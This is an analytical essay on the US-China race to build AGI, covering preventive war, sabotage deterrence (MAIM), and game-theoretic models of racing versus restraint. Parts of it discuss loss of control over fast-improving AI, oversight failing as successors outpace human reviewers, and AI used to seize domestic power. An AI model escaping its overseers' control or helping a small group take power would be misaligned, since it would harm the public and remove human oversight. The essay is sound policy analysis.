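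Its best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners early access, and developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. This example gives a more realistic picture of what a lead of a few months can provide, because the leader got a real security benefit but did not gain control over anyone.

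Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, stop them from copying its models and promote American AI in foreign markets. The company would benefit even if its forecast for 2028 were wrong.

### Who gains from waiting?

Racers also argue that AGI should come soon because the United States is stronger now than it will be later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts rough numbers on this. One of its authors guessed each country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, assuming that AI itself does not take over:

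| AI research fully automated by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 85% | 10% |
| End of 2035 | 55% | 30% |
| End of 2045 | 35% | 50% |

The other author put the United States' chance of winning the race at 95%, 80% and 50% for these three dates, and the chance of any country gaining a decisive advantage at 90%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying these gives the United States about an 86%, 60% and 30% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and China about 5%, 15% and 30%. The two authors disagree about how strong China would become, but both expect its chances to rise steeply.

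One argument is that the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips today, but China may learn to make its own. A later takeoff would also depend more on building chip factories quickly, and China may be better at expanding its industry. A takeoff in 2027 would probably come from better software, where the United States leads.

Even so, both authors think the future would go best if automation came around 2035 rather than sooner. A sudden American takeoff in 2027 could let a handful of people seize power, and the first author puts that risk at 22%, compared with 10% in 2035. They admit that the ranking could have changed if they had made the estimates on a different day.

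China's growing strength is also a poor reason to hurry in the next few years. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at ten times China's and growing. If these figures are right and the United States keeps its export controls, a delay of a year or two would leave it further ahead in chips. China might still catch up through smuggling, distillation or theft, but better enforcement and security would address those more directly than faster development would.

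The argument is stronger when the alternative is a delay of decades. One commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a forum post written before GPT-4's release, thought the point about China was important if the alternative was to wait 30 years, but less so if it was to wait ten. Another suggested that longer timelines would mean more competitors of every kind. The post itself adds that chips keep getting cheaper, so companies that waited to spend heavily could scale up much more suddenly.

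If AGI arrives soon, fewer countries will plausibly be competing to build it. Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded companies at the frontier, and over time cheaper chips and published methods could help other countries reach it. But the best systems have become more expensive even as older capabilities have become cheap, so the number of serious contenders may not grow as quickly as the number of countries with useful AI. An early arrival also limits the number of rivals only at the start, because once one country has AGI, every other country knows that it can be built and has a strong reason to try.

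### Would the leader gain a decisive strategic advantage?

The premise that a capability gap gives dominance is the weakest part of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI even if a one-level lead would never be enough. The leader would then have to get many levels ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several ways for a rival to prevent this. Copying an advance is often easier than making it, and a rival can learn from the leader's models by distillation. It can also steal the models. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three out of five, where level five means holding off the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states. A rival that expected to lose everything could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

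Better AI may also be slow to increase military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a country is unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Finally, a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI, and an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely.

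Racers can reply that a fast takeoff would put the leader many levels ahead. If each level is one doubling of capability, a six-month lead puts the leader one and a half levels ahead when capability doubles every four months, and about eight levels ahead at Aschenbrenner's pace. Even at that pace, the 15 levels in the example would require a lead of about 11 months. The levels are only an illustration, but they show that the premise depends heavily on both a very fast takeoff and a long lead.

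Aschenbrenner largely agrees with the critics about theft. He warned in 2024 that China would steal the key algorithms within 12 to 24 months unless American companies greatly improved their security, and that with stolen models it could overtake the United States by being less careful. He wants the companies locked down. Until they are, faster American research also speeds up Chinese research, so even on his own argument security has to come before speed. He also expects strong incentives to attack data centres before a leader pulls away, so a longer lead would help only if the leader could defend its data centres.

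Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of their objections conclusive. To reflect this doubt, they change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, lowering the value of racing against a rival that holds back from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival races, a country still gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a government unsure of its rival would still race. To reach their conclusion, they also need their other claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

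### What would the winner do with a year?

Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do next, when China would know AGI is possible and have begun its own crash programme. It could try to cripple the Chinese programme by hacking, or seek a UN ban and enforce it with air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology to buy China off. Or it could do nothing, and have a year of rapid economic growth before China caught up.

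Gwern suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest. After 1945 the United States could in theory have kept its nuclear monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union, as the mathematician John von Neumann urged, but it was never going to. A decisive strategic advantage is of little use to a government unwilling to use it. Gwern also rejects the idea of asking the AGI for a plan, because the plans that would work may be ones the government has already refused to carry out.

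Aschenbrenner's answer is that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other rivals a deal in which it leaves their internal affairs alone and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they accept limits on dangerous technology. He expects them to agree because they will know they have lost. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

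That precedent is not very encouraging. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China already had nuclear weapons. The treaty helped stop other countries from getting them, but it did not stop America's main rivals. A losing power would also have to believe that the winner would keep its promises after becoming strong enough to break them.

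Other racers could drop the claim that the winner will dominate and argue, as Anthropic does, that a lead would provide time to strengthen defences and influence the rules. This is easier to defend, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that coming second is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate, because the loser may catch up in time. A temporary advantage could justify export controls and heavy spending on security, but it is a much weaker reason to accept a higher risk of losing control of AI. Astral Codex Ten complains that many people treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but as a race that must not be lost when someone proposes a delay.

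## Why do the same assumptions strengthen the case for restraint?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, as racers believe, then a race to build it would be so dangerous that even the winner could end up worse off. The paper borrows two beliefs from Aschenbrenner and other racers: that superintelligence would be this powerful, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. It works out what a race would be like if both were true, without trying to settle whether the first is.

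Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner must avoid a war with its rivals while it is building the AI, keep control of the AI once it works, and prevent the people who run it from seizing power at home. They don't attach probabilities to these, but a country with, for example, an 80% chance of succeeding at each would have only a 51% chance of succeeding at all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Why would a rival attack first?

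Political scientists use the term "preventive war" for a war fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1995 James Fearon explained how what he called a commitment problem could lead two rational governments to fight such a war even though both would prefer a deal. The rising side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, because nobody will be able to enforce the promise.

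For example, suppose country A is close to superintelligence, country B is behind, and they are disputing something worth 100 points. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning it, and the war would do 10 points of damage to each side. Each can therefore expect 40 points from fighting now (half of 100, minus 10). Once A has superintelligence, B's chance of winning falls to 5%. B would then expect to lose 5 points by fighting (5% of 100, minus 10), so A could take everything without a war.

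A could offer today to leave B with 45 points forever and keep 55 for itself, which both sides would prefer to war. But A will have no reason to keep its word once B can no longer hurt it, and B knows this. B can get 40 points by fighting now or almost nothing later, so it attacks.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose A can make irreversible concessions worth up to 10 points a year, such as payments that B spends at once. If B's chance of winning a war falls by five percentage points a year, B loses 5 points by waiting a year, and A can make up the loss. If the whole drop comes within a year, B loses 40 points by waiting, and A can make up only 10 of them. A can therefore compensate B during a slow takeoff but may be unable to during a fast one.

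B's decision also depends on how much harm it expects from a war. If it rated that harm above 50 points, it would rather submit than fight, and a nuclear war would surely do more harm than that. Katzke and Futerman reply that B might hope to limit the fighting by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. It could decide that some risk of nuclear retaliation was better than permanent defeat.

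They consider three ways A might avoid an attack. B might not realise what superintelligence means, but then B would not be racing and A would have no reason to hurry. A might hide the project, but its electricity use, construction and chip orders would be hard to conceal. Or B might hold off because it still expected to win, which requires a race so close that A has no lead to give up for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either, because B has more reason to attack if it can't keep pace by stealing A's research.

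Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power this far. He argues in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) that AGI will not enable a country to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or to build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, B could still threaten retaliation after A's breakthrough, so A could not dictate terms.

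But B's leaders will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if the strike were technically impossible. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions make such a war more likely. The risk is greatest when leaders expect rapid change and a decisive, durable first-mover advantage, according to a RAND finding quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

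Those beliefs also motivate racing. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks advisers who persuade governments that AI will be enormously powerful may help them prepare, but may also make them more willing to go to war over it. According to RAND's summary, which the Argentine defence university UNDEF reprinted in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could intensify the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

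No country has yet fought a war over AI, so researchers have turned to games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game in which players run governments and AI companies. Governments that fall behind sometimes use military force, and companies become less careful about safety. This shows that people who accept the premises can conclude that they should attack. The game is weak evidence about what real leaders would do, because the players risk nothing and the designers decide how powerful the AI becomes.

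RAND has built a game called Breakwater to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about timelines affect the risks they take (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). RAND describes its lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so it is too early to treat the game as a test of whether short timelines lead to war.

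### Less time to find and fix faults

A decisive strategic advantage makes loss of control more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could probably defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the assumptions behind racing also make it more likely.

A decisive advantage probably requires a fast takeoff, since rivals could catch up or intervene during a slower one. But a fast takeoff also leaves the least time for safety work.

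Suppose a safety team needs four months to test a system, find a dangerous fault and fix it. If capability doubles every four months, the newest system will be twice as capable as the one tested by the time the fix is ready. If capability doubles every month, it will be 16 times as capable, and at Aschenbrenner's pace it will be about 46 times as capable. A method that works on one system may fail on a much more capable one. For instance, human reviewers who could follow the first system's reasoning might be unable to follow its successor's. The team would then have to start again with even less time.

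Racing makes this worse because every researcher and chip a company devotes to safety is one it could have used to get ahead. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argues in the RAND collection that companies are already cutting corners. He expects the consequences to grow from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures as AI becomes more capable.

Supporters of racing could reply that automated researchers would speed up safety work too. If they made it four times as fast, the four-month repair would take one month, and the team would fall no further behind with a doubling every month than human researchers do with one every four months. This is a good reply, but some problems may appear only after months of use, and the developer would be relying on AI researchers to check their successors before it knew whether it could trust those researchers.

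### Secrecy and power at home

Short timelines also give governments a reason to work in secret. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would worry about theft and attack, and would have little time to set up public oversight. It might move the work into a few guarded sites and limit who knew about it. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would make the project more vulnerable to a single military strike. Fewer outsiders would also be able to notice a safety problem.

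*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AGI crisis. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted aggressive action that bypassed normal government process. A role-play cannot show what a real administration would do, but the reaction is understandable, because an ordinary interagency review looks too slow if a few months could decide who dominates the world.

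If a project builds an AI powerful enough to dominate other countries, the people who control it would also gain power over their fellow citizens. Those in control might be a company's executives, the project's leaders or part of the security services. Someone attempting a coup today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but an AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Katzke and Futerman compare the AI to a soldier who should refuse an illegal order, and conclude that it would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions.

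Deciding what those principles are and who may change them would take time and public argument, and a secret crash programme would have neither. The United States could therefore beat China and still lose the liberal democracy it raced to protect. Forethought saw this danger in a sudden American takeoff in 2027.

Secrecy also increases the risk of war, since a rival that cannot see what is happening may assume the worst. In her contribution to the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps makes an unusual case for speed. She argues that the most dangerous period is a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when countries are likely to misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would know what to expect. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but a country that feared theft or sabotage would be inclined to go faster and hide more.

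### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, two months after his "AI War" advertisement, Alexandr Wang published a plan for avoiding an all-out race with Eric Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Each country knows that the others will do this, so none makes the attempt.

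In the earlier example, B would threaten A's data centres instead of starting a war over the full 100 points. If the threat worked, A would stop short of superintelligence, and B would not have to carry out the threat or rely on a promise about what A would do with superintelligence.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims. The first is a forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, whether or not anyone wants this. The second is a recommendation to encourage such a standoff, because the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives the forecast some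 support. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in its model, though the option of a pre-emptive strike makes that outcome less stable.

RAND researchers have been among the plan's main critics, beginning with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Smaller acts of sabotage are more plausible, but a damaged project might recover in months. Mueller adds that many forms of sabotage are hard to attribute, and therefore hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

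The essay also objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack, because a research programme approaches superintelligence gradually, without a clear event like a missile launch. A red line such as "AI now does most of the research" would be almost impossible to observe from abroad. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only estimate the company's acceleration within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information.

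A fast takeoff makes detection harder still. Suppose B needs three months to gather intelligence, confirm it and decide what to do. If A's capability doubles every four months, A will be 1.7 times as capable when B is ready to act. If it doubles every month, A will be eight times as capable. A software-only intelligence explosion would also run on existing data centres, so satellite images might show nothing new.

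B could wait for better evidence and miss its chance to attack. A would then avoid a war but face the rapid takeoff in which loss of control is most likely. Or B could attack early on weak evidence and perhaps destroy a project that was far from superintelligence. The plan works best if progress is slow enough to monitor, but a slow takeoff also makes a sudden bid for dominance less likely to succeed.

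Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose reducing the damage that a rival's lead could do, rather than trying to win the race or limit the pace of AI progress. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Frelinger warns that countries may act unpredictably because of "self-induced fears" about AGI. Stronger defences could calm those fears by making it possible to survive falling behind, but they would not stop a country from losing control of its own AI.

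### What if the less careful side wins?

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and still want to race. If somebody is going to build superintelligence under pressure, they would rather the more careful side built it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes racing, attributes this view to one camp within AI safety. Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, so they prefer that their own company or country build it.

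Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example that shows why racing appeals to governments. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it expects would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about national survival treats those two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead because 10% is less than 20%, even though it is risking human extinction.

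The result depends on leaving out the other barriers. If going ahead also brings a 12% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk rises to about 21% (1 − 0.9 × 0.88), and holding back is slightly better. Haste could also remove the advantage of being the careful side by raising the American chance of losing control from 10% to 20%.

The comparison also treats Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton considered the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity. If China would keep control of its AI, and Chinese dominance were half as bad as extinction, a 20% chance of that dominance would be no worse than a 10% chance of extinction.

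But the racers' case becomes much stronger if China is certain to build superintelligence unless the United States does so first. Racing would then be better even with a 75% chance of disaster, if an equally bad outcome were otherwise guaranteed. So the reply depends on a forecast that China will keep going, be less careful and not change course if the United States does. If China is racing mainly because it fears American dominance, a restraint agreement it could verify might reduce the 20% risk instead of letting China build superintelligence first.

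This is why Katzke and Futerman see the race as a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

But short timelines also make it harder for the two countries to build trust. In the game-theoretic model from RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, inspections become much less effective once AGI seems imminent, because there is too little time left to punish a country caught cheating. RAND suggests that countries agree early on penalties and rewards that would still matter after AGI arrives. One possibility would be to share AGI's benefits only with countries that had kept the agreement. But the first country to build AGI would have to honour that promise when it no longer needed to, and Fearon's theory gives its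 rivals reason to doubt that it would.

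## What do game-theoretic models say about when racing is rational?

Game-theoretic models can show which beliefs would make racing rational, but they can't settle whether a government should race. In most of them, the choice depends on whether the benefit of coming first is larger than the extra danger that racing creates. Even if the danger is larger, a country may race because it expects its rival to. A shorter timeline can favour either racing or restraint, even if everyone's estimates of the benefit and the danger stay the same.

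### Safety as a cost on speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

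A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and 1 minus its enmity towards the winner if a rival succeeds. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it dislikes its rivals. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Each team keeps cutting until these two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is:

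safety = range of capabilities / (enmity × number of teams)

The range of capabilities measures how much teams can differ in skill relative to what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. With two teams, a range of 1 and full enmity, the safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, safety reaches its maximum of 1, so the chance of disaster is zero.

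If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67% with full enmity, and from zero to 42% with half the enmity.

This is a problem for supporters of inspections, because inspections could reveal how close a race is. But in the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), learning about a rival's capability has two opposing effects on risk, because the rivals may discover that they are far apart or that they are close. Inspectors would also mainly check whether a country is keeping to an agreement, rather than how capable it is.

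Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A fast takeoff would make small leads matter more.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot stay out of the race, and they get nothing until somebody builds the AI. The model therefore cannot represent a longer or shorter timeline.

### A single decision

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) first model a single decision, then extend the model to include time. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI first and get a payoff of *A*, while the other gets *B*.

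If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, war and the misuse of AI to make weapons.

When both stay at baseline, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating alone is therefore better if:

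(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is how much more likely the country is to come first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. These numbers and the payoffs in the examples that follow are illustrative. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 8 more than second, so the gain is 1.6 before subtracting *c*.

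| A country's expected payoff | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a side a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (6.6 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3.4). When *c* is 2, it is a coordination game, because racing against a rival that holds back yields 5.6, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint.

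Mutual restraint can still be hard to achieve in the coordination game. If the rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* anyway, and a country that holds back only makes itself more likely to come second. With *c* at 2, a country gains 0.4 by holding back if its rival does too, and loses 1.6 if the rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. If *c* were 3.2, the threshold would fall to 50%.

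Takeoff speed would affect several of the numbers in this model, although it is not itself a variable. If a fast takeoff made first place worth 20 instead of 10, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. That would favour racing unless the fast takeoff also raised *c* by more than 2. Racers and advocates of restraint can therefore agree that takeoff will be fast but disagree about which increase is larger.

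### How a shorter timeline can favour either choice

Abraham and colleagues model time by dividing the race into rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, so a lower *p* means a shorter timeline. If *p* is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average, and if *p* is 0.5, it takes two.

In every round without AGI, each country earns *C* from ordinary AI progress if both stay at baseline, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. *F* could be higher than *C* because better products bring in more revenue, or lower because rushing is expensive and causes accidents.

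Suppose first that each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. On average there are *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds before the one in which AGI arrives. A country's total payoff is then its expected payoff from AGI plus that number of rounds times what it earns in each. Mutual restraint is stable if neither country would gain by accelerating alone:

0.5*A* + 0.5*B* + *C* × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* + *F* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

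This rearranges to:

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

The second bracket on the left is the net gain from accelerating alone at the moment AGI arrives, which is positive if the prize outweighs the danger and negative if it doesn't. The fraction in front of it grows as the timeline shortens, from 1/9 when *p* is 0.9 to 1 when *p* is 0.5, so the net gain or loss counts nine times as much. A shorter timeline therefore makes restraint harder to sustain if there is a net gain and easier if there is a net loss.

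Both cases below use the same values of *A*, *B* and *x* as before, with *C* = 1. In the first, the prize outweighs the danger (*c* = 1), but accelerating has a lower payoff than restraint before AGI arrives (*F* = 0.8). In the second, the danger outweighs the prize (*c* = 2), but accelerating has a higher payoff than restraint before AGI arrives (*F* = 1.2).

| | Long timeline (*p* = 0.9) | Short timeline (*p* = 0.5) |
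|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 1, *F* = 0.8** | Both hold back: 15. Accelerate alone: 13.8. Restraint is stable. | Both hold back: 7. Accelerate alone: 7.4. Restraint fails. |
| ***c* = 2, *F* = 1.2** | Both hold back: 15. Accelerate alone: 16.4. Restraint fails. | Both hold back: 7. Accelerate alone: 6.8. Restraint is stable. |

In the first case, a country that accelerates loses 0.2 a round and gains 0.6 when AGI arrives. Accelerating is worthwhile over a single round but not over nine, and the break-even point is an average wait of four rounds.

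In the second case, the country earns an extra 0.2 a round but loses 0.4 when AGI arrives. With a long timeline, it gets nine rounds of extra earnings, which outweigh that loss, but with a short timeline it gets only one, which does not. The country breaks even when the average wait for AGI is three rounds.

The timeline matters only in these mixed cases, where accelerating is better at one stage and worse at the other. If accelerating is better both before AGI and when it arrives, restraint fails however long the wait, and if it is worse at both stages, restraint is always stable. Abraham and colleagues say cooperation is easier when the chance of AGI in any round is low, but under fixed strategies this is true only when the prize outweighs the danger.

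In practice, accelerating probably brings more benefits than restraint even before AGI arrives, because whoever has the better model first gets more customers and military uses. If so, a country that thinks the prize outweighs the danger should race at any timeline, while one that thinks the danger is greater has more reason to hold back as AGI gets closer.

But a shorter timeline never makes it easier to leave a race that has already begun. A country that slows down alone still incurs *c* and becomes less likely to come first. It might gain more per round by slowing down, but a shorter timeline leaves fewer rounds for that gain to add up.

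### The threat of punishment

Countries can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a strategy called a grim trigger. Both countries begin at baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. A country that cheats gets a head start for only one round, which matters only if AGI arrives in that round. After that, both countries race and earn *D* a round until AGI arrives.

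With *c* still including the danger from that race, restraint is stable if:

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a country keeps by cooperating, and the right side is what it gains from one round of cheating. If *D* is 0.5, the threat makes restraint stable in both cases where it failed before. With *c* at 1 and a short timeline, cooperating is worth 7 and cheating 6.45. With *c* at 2 and a long timeline, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating about 9.3.

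If mutual restraint has a higher payoff than a mutual race, the punishment works when the timeline is long enough, but it can fail when the timeline is very short. In the example with *c* = 1, restraint fails once *p* drops below about 0.3, where the average wait is 1.4 rounds.

A round has to be long enough for a country to detect cheating and respond. If that takes a year, the countries in this example could no longer sustain restraint once AGI was expected within 17 months. If it takes a month, they could sustain it until AGI was about six weeks away. Better monitoring could therefore partly make up for a short timeline.

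Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive also helps sustain cooperation. If both countries knew which round would be the last, neither could punish cheating in that round, so both would cheat. Knowing this, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and cooperation would unravel back to the first round. This doesn't happen in the model because AGI could arrive in any round. A forecast that convinced both governments of an exact date could therefore harm an agreement more than a vague belief that AGI was near.

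### What RAND's model leaves out

In this model, *p* doesn't depend on what the countries do, so accelerating makes a country more likely to come first but doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. Results about timelines can depend on this assumption. In the case where restraint failed with a long timeline, suppose that one country accelerating alone also reduced *p* from 0.9 to 0.8. That country would then have four rounds of extra earnings instead of nine, and its total would fall from 16.4 to 10.4, well below the 15 it could get from mutual restraint. This comparison understates the gains from racing, because the model doesn't count the benefits of getting AGI sooner.

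The model also keeps the chance of AGI arriving the same in every round, so it cannot represent an accelerating takeoff. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change, with payoffs very different from those of earlier AI. If progress is continuous, the advantage of being ahead would build up in steps, and rivals could respond to each one.

Both countries keep working towards AGI at the baseline pace, and one of them eventually builds it. The finding that mutual baseline development is stable is therefore weak support for a moratorium, which would be a larger sacrifice and might need stricter inspection.

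In the model, both countries also have the same payoffs and beliefs about AGI, though real governments may differ in either. Finally, the danger is no greater when two countries accelerate than when one does. If a second racer added to the danger, a country might do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Edward Roussel and six co-authors replace the baseline pace with a pause in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but a country that pauses is less likely to win. Whether it should pause depends on four variables:

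- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if it makes no difference who wins safely to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win
- technological uncertainty, which makes the more capable or faster side less certain to win

Depending on these values, the two countries are in one of four "worlds".

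| World | What is rational |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The paper's formulas give the boundaries between these worlds. Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if its rival races.

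Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a burst of speed is then less likely to decide the race.

A gap between the countries can make restraint harder. Suppose losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Two evenly matched countries would be in the Trust world, but if one is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, they are in the Subversion world. The laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but 38% if it alone races. So it races, while the leader still prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe.

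The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If the risk were 5%, two evenly matched countries would race as long as losing control was less than about 2.9 times as bad as a safe win was good. Above 5.2 times, each would pause whatever the other did. That threshold is 8.9 at a 15% risk. It is lower at 5% because the model ties a racer's speed to the risk it takes, so a racer taking less risk is also less of a threat.

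The paper also assumes that a moratorium is certain to solve the safety problem. In its model, if both countries pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, but with no risk. A country that expected a pause to reduce the risk only from 15% to 10% would have less reason to agree to one.

The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are evidence of more concern, but they don't show which of the four worlds a government thinks it is in. Two authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. The model also has no timeline, because each country decides only once.

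### How likely does disaster have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler test. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who claimed that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

If nobody builds superintelligence, both countries get 0. If one country builds it and keeps control, that country gets *W* and its rival gets −*W*. The country that builds it loses control with probability *q*, in which case both get *D*, a large negative number.

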